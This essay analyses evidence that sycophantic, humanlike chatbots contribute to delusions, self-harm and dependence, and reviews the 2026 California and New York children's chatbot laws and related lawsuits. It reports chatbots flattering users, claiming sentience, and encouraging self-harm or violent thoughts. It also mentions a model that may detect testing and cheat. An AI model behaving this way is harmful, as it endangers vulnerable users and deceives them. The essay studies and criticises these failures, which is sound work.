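The worst harms are known mainly from individual cases. In its investigation of OpenAI, The New York Times counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), gives the newspaper's count as over 50. These cases show that crises happen during chatbot use, but with hundreds of millions of users, many people would have a crisis in any given month even if chatbots had no effect.

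For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group. About half the logs involved pseudoscientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved sentient AI. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. An AI model labeled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' own 78% of the time in a sample they checked.

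The researchers found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, though the figure is more than 70% in a chart that averages across participants. Both figures depend on a broad definition of sycophancy that includes summarizing what the user has just said. The chatbots did this in 36% of their messages, and good therapists do it too. More worryingly, 37.5% of the messages told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

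Even that figure can't show a cause, because nobody knows how often the same chatbots said such things to people who came to no harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of harmed users had a highly sycophantic chatbot. If 90% of similar but unharmed users had one too, sycophancy would not distinguish the two groups. If only 45% did, the odds of having had one would be 11 times higher among the harmed users, which would be good reason to suspect sycophancy. The *Science* results suggest that affirmation is very common in ordinary use, so a high rate among harmed users is not surprising. A comparison group would not settle whether sycophancy causes harm either, because a person with grandiose beliefs may draw more agreement out of a chatbot. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and that their sample is not representative.

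The logs are better evidence of how chatbots behave in a crisis. After the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time and encouraged or facilitated it about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Encouraging self-harm or violent thoughts is a failure whether or not it changed what the user did.

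*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study of real conversations, gives a rate, which the case reports do not. It found signs that a user's grasp of reality had actually become distorted in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. That is rare, but at that rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 48,000 such cases among them. The rate covers all causes of distortion, not just sycophancy, and it counts conversations rather than people, so one person whose grasp of reality worsens over a long period could account for many of them.

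### Other explanations

A chatbot's imitation of a person may matter as much as its flattery. In all but one of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to express it back and to imply sentience within the next three messages. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation tended to continue for more than twice as long.

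The experiments suggest that acting like a person and agreeing with users cause different harms. In one of the *Science* experiments, researchers varied separately whether a reply agreed with the user and whether it sounded warm and human. Only agreement affected people's judgment of the dispute. In Kirk's trial, relationship-seeking behavior increased attachment and made people more likely to believe that AI is conscious. So a rule or fix aimed at flattery might do little about attachment, and a colder chatbot could still agree with everything users say.

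Long conversations may also contribute to the harms. JCOTS cites research suggesting that safeguards can fail as a conversation goes on, and Moore and colleagues found that romantic messages and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. The median conversation in their logs had 14 messages, but the average works out at about 82, so a few were extremely long. If safeguards do weaken with length, features that prolong conversations could be dangerous even if no single message is. But a user who is already absorbed in a delusion will also talk for longer, and the logs can't separate this effect from any harm caused by the length itself.

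Some of the people harmed were probably vulnerable before they opened the app. *Who's in Charge?* found markers of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations, and distortion was more common in conversations with signs of vulnerability. The chatbot's design could still be a cause, because validation may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone on the edge of psychosis. In the experiments, ordinary users also showed the milder effects. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI were not worse affected.

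Finally, a chatbot may fail in a crisis because nobody built it to handle one, which is a design failure but has little to do with sycophancy or engagement. JCOTS describes a study of simulated emergencies involving adolescents in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22.2% of the time. The gap suggests that crisis protocols could prevent some of the worst outcomes without changing how agreeable a chatbot is.

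### Evidence of benefit

Companion chatbots also help some people, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than journaling or watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief seemed to come from feeling heard. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the participants who texted a peer had first met that person briefly in person.

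Chatbots designed as treatment have also had encouraging results. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. But JCOTS notes a study of another specialized chatbot whose benefits had become negligible by three months. Most companion apps have no clinical purpose, so these results are better evidence of what chatbots can do than of how the apps people are using affect them.

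According to *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), companion chatbots can be highly useful to isolated people, but heavy and emotionally dependent use can make loneliness worse, particularly for people who already lack human support. A restriction that takes the companion away could therefore hurt some of the people it is meant to protect.

Many users want warmth, and the *Science* results suggest that a chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic. But the two may be hard to separate in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite their earlier finding that training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic, so a developer that wants only warmth would have to test for sycophancy.

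### How far the causal evidence goes

JCOTS concluded in August 2026 that there was "little scientific evidence" for general, population-level causal links between design features and emotional harms. That seems right for delusions, self-harm and lasting dependence, but it is too sweeping for the milder harms. Randomized trials have shown that sycophancy changes how people judge a conflict and where they want to go for advice, and that relationship-seeking behavior increases attachment. These effects are mostly small, and nobody knows whether they grow or fade over years.

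Evidence on severe harm is scarce partly because detecting rare events takes very large trials. Suppose that one user in 10,000 has a severe crisis in a given month, and that a sycophantic chatbot doubles the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group, more than 100 times the number in Kirk's whole trial. Academic researchers can't run such a trial, and an ethics board would not let them. But companies already run A/B tests, and the largest have enough users to check whether signs of crisis are more common with one version than another. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized data on such events with independent researchers. JCOTS attributed part of the uncertainty to the lack of independent testing and incident reporting, and recommended that Virginia legislate without waiting for the science to mature.

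## Can the law regulate a chatbot's design rather than its content?

In the autumn of 2026, while the science was still immature, California and New York enacted laws on chatbots and children that combine design rules with output rules. A design rule governs how a company builds or runs a chatbot, including its memory, notifications, time limits or testing. An output rule, such as a ban on flattery, governs what the chatbot says.

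### Why reformers prefer design rules

Reformers prefer design rules partly because they think chatbots do harm as a result of companies training them to win approval and selecting the versions that bring users back. If they are right, a rule about training or selection addresses the cause. An output rule leaves regulators to judge replies one at a time.

Design rules may also be easier to defend in court. Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts speech because of its content must usually be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few such laws survive that test. A one-hour limit on a session applies whatever the chatbot says, so it may not have to meet that standard. Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue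 over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed because their claim concerned Snap's own design rather than anyone's post. Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to this immunity, since their own models write the replies.

Whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech is not settled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), a staff analysis of a bill on children's chatbots, reviews the arguments. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court generally affirmed that the First Amendment protects platforms' editorial choices even when algorithms carry them out. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a concurrence that the protection may weaken as an AI system acts with less human direction. The committee's staff concluded that a state may restrict an AI that is "operating on its own." They also cited the legal scholar Eugene Volokh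 and his co-authors, who note that a model carefully built to reflect people's views may be a conduit for those people's speech.

One of the bill's supporters called sycophancy "a curated design choice." A company that chose its chatbot's personality more deliberately is easier to blame for it, but it also has a better argument that the personality is the company's own expression.

### How California moved from engagement to flattery

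An early version of SB 243, a 2025 California bill by state senator Steve Padilla, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators dropped this requirement before passing the bill. The enacted version required a protocol for suicidal users and, for known minors, break reminders at least every three hours.

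Another 2025 bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harms it listed, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use.

Padilla tried again in 2026 with SB 1119. The spring draft defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement." It would have required companies to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies, meaning those likely to substantially impair a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. To prove a violation, a prosecutor would have needed, as well as the replies themselves, evidence of the company's purpose, such as internal memos, or of the effect, such as an A/B test in which the more validating version brought more people back.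 OpenAI had results of roughly this kind for HH, the version of GPT-4o it withdrew in April 2025.

The definition was still in the bill on June 25, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), but it was removed before Newsom signed the final version, known as Adam's Law, on September 10. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child.

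The new wording is easier to enforce, because nobody has to prove why the chatbot flattered the child. But it also covers less, since a reply like "You were right to ignore your sister's calls" validates the user without praising them. In the *Science* experiments, this sort of affirmation made people more convinced they were right.

Because the rule requires "reasonable measures," a single flattering reply does not break the law if the company took reasonable steps to prevent it. A court would therefore have to examine the company's testing and safeguards as well as the chat log. The same standard applies to thirteen other behaviors, including claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging breaks. These provisions are closer to output rules than to design rules, because they still define what the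 company must prevent by what the chatbot says.

The law also contains real design rules:

- Memory of past conversations and push notifications are off by default.
- A child can use a chatbot for one hour at a time and for two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots.
- Only a parent can change these defaults, although companies may turn memory on for users aged 16 and over if they have effective safeguards.
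- Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce those it identifies.
- Independent auditors must check compliance, first by January 2029 and then every two years. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027. A company that does not determine users' ages must give the children's protections to all users, including any adults.

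An update like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 would probably count as a substantial modification and require a risk assessment. But the assessment covers only physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. A company could conclude that a more flattering chatbot posed none of these risks and release it. The enacted law requires companies to mitigate only the risks to children identified in the assessment, whereas the June version covered any risk to children. This gives companies some reason not to search thoroughly for risks, though the audits should help.

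### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on October 28, 2026 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press, 2026). The State Senate's website lists the law as chapter 368 (Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to its text (New York State Senate, *An act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

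Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* called the bill "design-based," and the law does prohibit "design features." But it defines most of these features by the outputs they generate:

| Clause | Prohibited feature | Does it depend on what the chatbot says? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | Yes |
| (b) | Claiming or implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | Yes |
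| (c) | Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | Yes |
| (d) | Flattery or sycophancy | Yes |
| (e) | Raising the user's emotions without being asked | Yes |
| (f) | Using health or personal information from a previous session or from more than 12 hours earlier | No, it depends on which data the chatbot uses |
| (g) | Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | Yes, because the law defines deception by outputs |
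| (h) | Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors | Depends on the attorney general's regulations |
| (i) | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Yes |
| (j) | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help | Yes |
| (k) | Outputs that optimize engagement in a way that overrides safeguards | Partly, since one must also know how the system treats engagement and safety |
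| (l) | Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Yes |

Only the memory clause is clearly a design rule. The engagement clause comes closest to the critics' theory, but it applies only when engagement overrides a safeguard. A chatbot that gently encourages a child to keep talking, and has no safeguard against doing so, might not violate the clause.

New York's law is also stricter than California's about individual replies. It treats a feature as unsafe if it generates a prohibited output "at any point" in an interaction, and it has no "reasonable measures" standard. It also covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, not just those capable of meeting social needs. Companies must follow the rules for every user whose age they have not checked, and they can't rely on a user's own claim to be an adult.

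New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law does not define how to count violations. If a chatbot flattered 10,000 children, the maximum would be $25,000 if the faulty feature counted as one violation, and $250 million if each child did. California's maximum for the same number of children would be $50 million for negligence and $150 million for intentional violations. In California, children who suffer actual harm can also sue, or their parents can sue on their behalf. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the new law.

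Neither law restricts which reward signals a company trains on or which metrics it uses to choose between candidate models, although critics blame these decisions for the April 2025 update. In a nonbinding December 2025 letter, quoted in the California committee's analysis, 42 state attorneys general came closer to addressing these decisions. They urged AI companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" and to judge staff on safety outcomes, not just growth or revenue.

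### Objections to the laws

Business groups object that the laws are too broad and too vague. The Business Council of New York State warned that the state's bill would effectively ban minors from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Tech:NYC, a trade group for the city's technology companies, also raised concerns about the bill's breadth and its effect on speech. The concern about breadth has some basis, because the bill exempts a homework helper only if it can't respond on other topics, and a general assistant would have to avoid anything framed as a personal opinion. In California, a startup group argued that the spring draft's sycophancy rule was too vague to follow and would invite censorship.

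The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI policy, illustrated the difficulty with the sentence "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This might be the right thing to say to a child who has disclosed abuse, but an enforcer could read it as flattery or as a personal opinion. ChatGPT used very similar words in its April 2025 reply to the user who had stopped taking medication, so whether they are kind or dangerous depends on the conversation. Under California's phrase "disproportionate to the context", a court would at least have to consider that difference, while New York's law does not define flattery or sycophancy. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Forum, told Levy that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

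In the Forum's other example, a chatbot that learned of a child's peanut allergy on Monday could not, under New York's memory clause, use that information when the child asked for a recipe on Tuesday. The clause would also prevent it from considering suicidal thoughts mentioned the day before. Restricting memory is a sensible aim, since personal profiles can make models more likely to agree when they shouldn't, and Hochul defended the clause as a protection for sensitive information. But this design rule was badly drafted, because it left out the exception California made for information needed to keep the child safe.

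Supporters reply that chatbots should have to meet safety standards, as other children's products do. The California committee's staff argued that their bill covered "narrow specified abhorrent content" that would probably expose an adult to liability if said to a child. That is a good defense of the rules on self-harm and sexual content, but not of a rule against too much praise. New York's attorney general could narrow the vaguer clauses through regulations, although companies have only about two months between the signing and the effective date.

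Some child-safety advocates thought the California bill was too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute wanted it to cover substantial harms as well as severe ones, and wanted risk assessments to consider whether a model might detect that it was being tested and cheat. Oakland Privacy wanted the protections to extend to adults.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged either law in court, but related cases suggest that challenges are likely. In November, the technology trade group NetChoice sued New York over mandatory warnings on social media, which it regards as compelled speech (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). The group has also sued over the state's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts addictive feeds for minors (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). Hochul presented the chatbot law as building on that act. The feed restrictions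 are much closer to a design rule than a ban on flattery is, but NetChoice still argues that the act violates the First Amendment, so describing a law as design regulation does not prevent a lawsuit.

When a company sues may also matter. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* tracks a free-speech challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. The judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed before suing. The judge did not address whether the free-speech argument was likely to succeed.

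If the laws are challenged, New York's ban on flattery, a term the law does not define, looks more vulnerable than either state's rules on self-harm or California's time limits and testing requirements. Both laws direct courts to keep the remaining provisions if they strike one down, so the rest could survive a ruling against the flattery rules.

### Lawsuits

People who believe a chatbot harmed them can also sue under existing law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III sued the maker of Character.AI after he formed a romantic relationship with one of its chatbots and died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The judge also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within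 it. This essentially applies the distinction between design and output to product liability. The case later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective, and a trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts.

Legislators named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the legislators behind the bill, states as fact that he died "after coaching by ChatGPT," which is an allegation. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued in court that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help and that he broke its terms of use.

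A plaintiff who sues over a chatbot's design still has to prove causation, which generally means showing that the defect more likely than not contributed to the harm. Suppose a sycophantic chatbot doubled the risk of a crisis, from one user in 10,000 to two. One of those two crises would have happened anyway, so the statistics alone would give a 50% chance that the chatbot caused any particular crisis, just short of "more likely than not." Plaintiffs therefore rely heavily on evidence about the individual case. The best evidence is usually the chat log, so a lawsuit over design may still depend on what the chatbot said.

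On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as making unfounded safety claims. The states also allege that OpenAI manipulates users through sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion to increase engagement and build dependency. Other allegations concern violence, suicide, bad medical advice and children's data. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

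These suits largely avoid whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech, because the states object mainly to what OpenAI told customers, and the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial claims. But a company could respond to a ruling about its marketing by promising less, without making its chatbot less sycophantic. To force a change in design, the states would need to win on their broader claims or obtain a court order or settlement that required one. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, expects Florida's suit to influence legislation even if it fails. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) described it as a likely model for plaintiffs and a signal to lawmakers about what to prohibit.

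OpenAI's free-speech defense is also still in dispute. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman has asked a federal court to reject it in her suit alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, asked legislators to add a broader obligation, a general duty of care, to the 2026 bills. Adam's Law does not include one. Such a duty would typically require companies to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, whether or not a statute mentioned the feature responsible. It could cover unpredictable rewards, for instance, which Adam's Law does not list. But companies would have less warning of what was illegal, and juries would have to decide what reasonable care means while researchers still disagree about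 which features do harm. Business groups have already complained that children differ so much that it is nearly impossible to say what would cause a "reasonable child" severe psychological harm.

### Adults

Most of the new restrictions apply only to minors. New York's earlier companion law covers adults, but WSHU (2025) describes its main requirements as crisis protocols and a reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. No federal statute specifically restricts engagement-driven chatbot design for adults, though the general federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices could apply in some cases.

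Foreign regulators have gone somewhat further. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban protects adults, but ordinary flattery would rarely violate it. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 were more direct. They would have barred providers of humanlike chatbots from making addiction or dependence a design goal.
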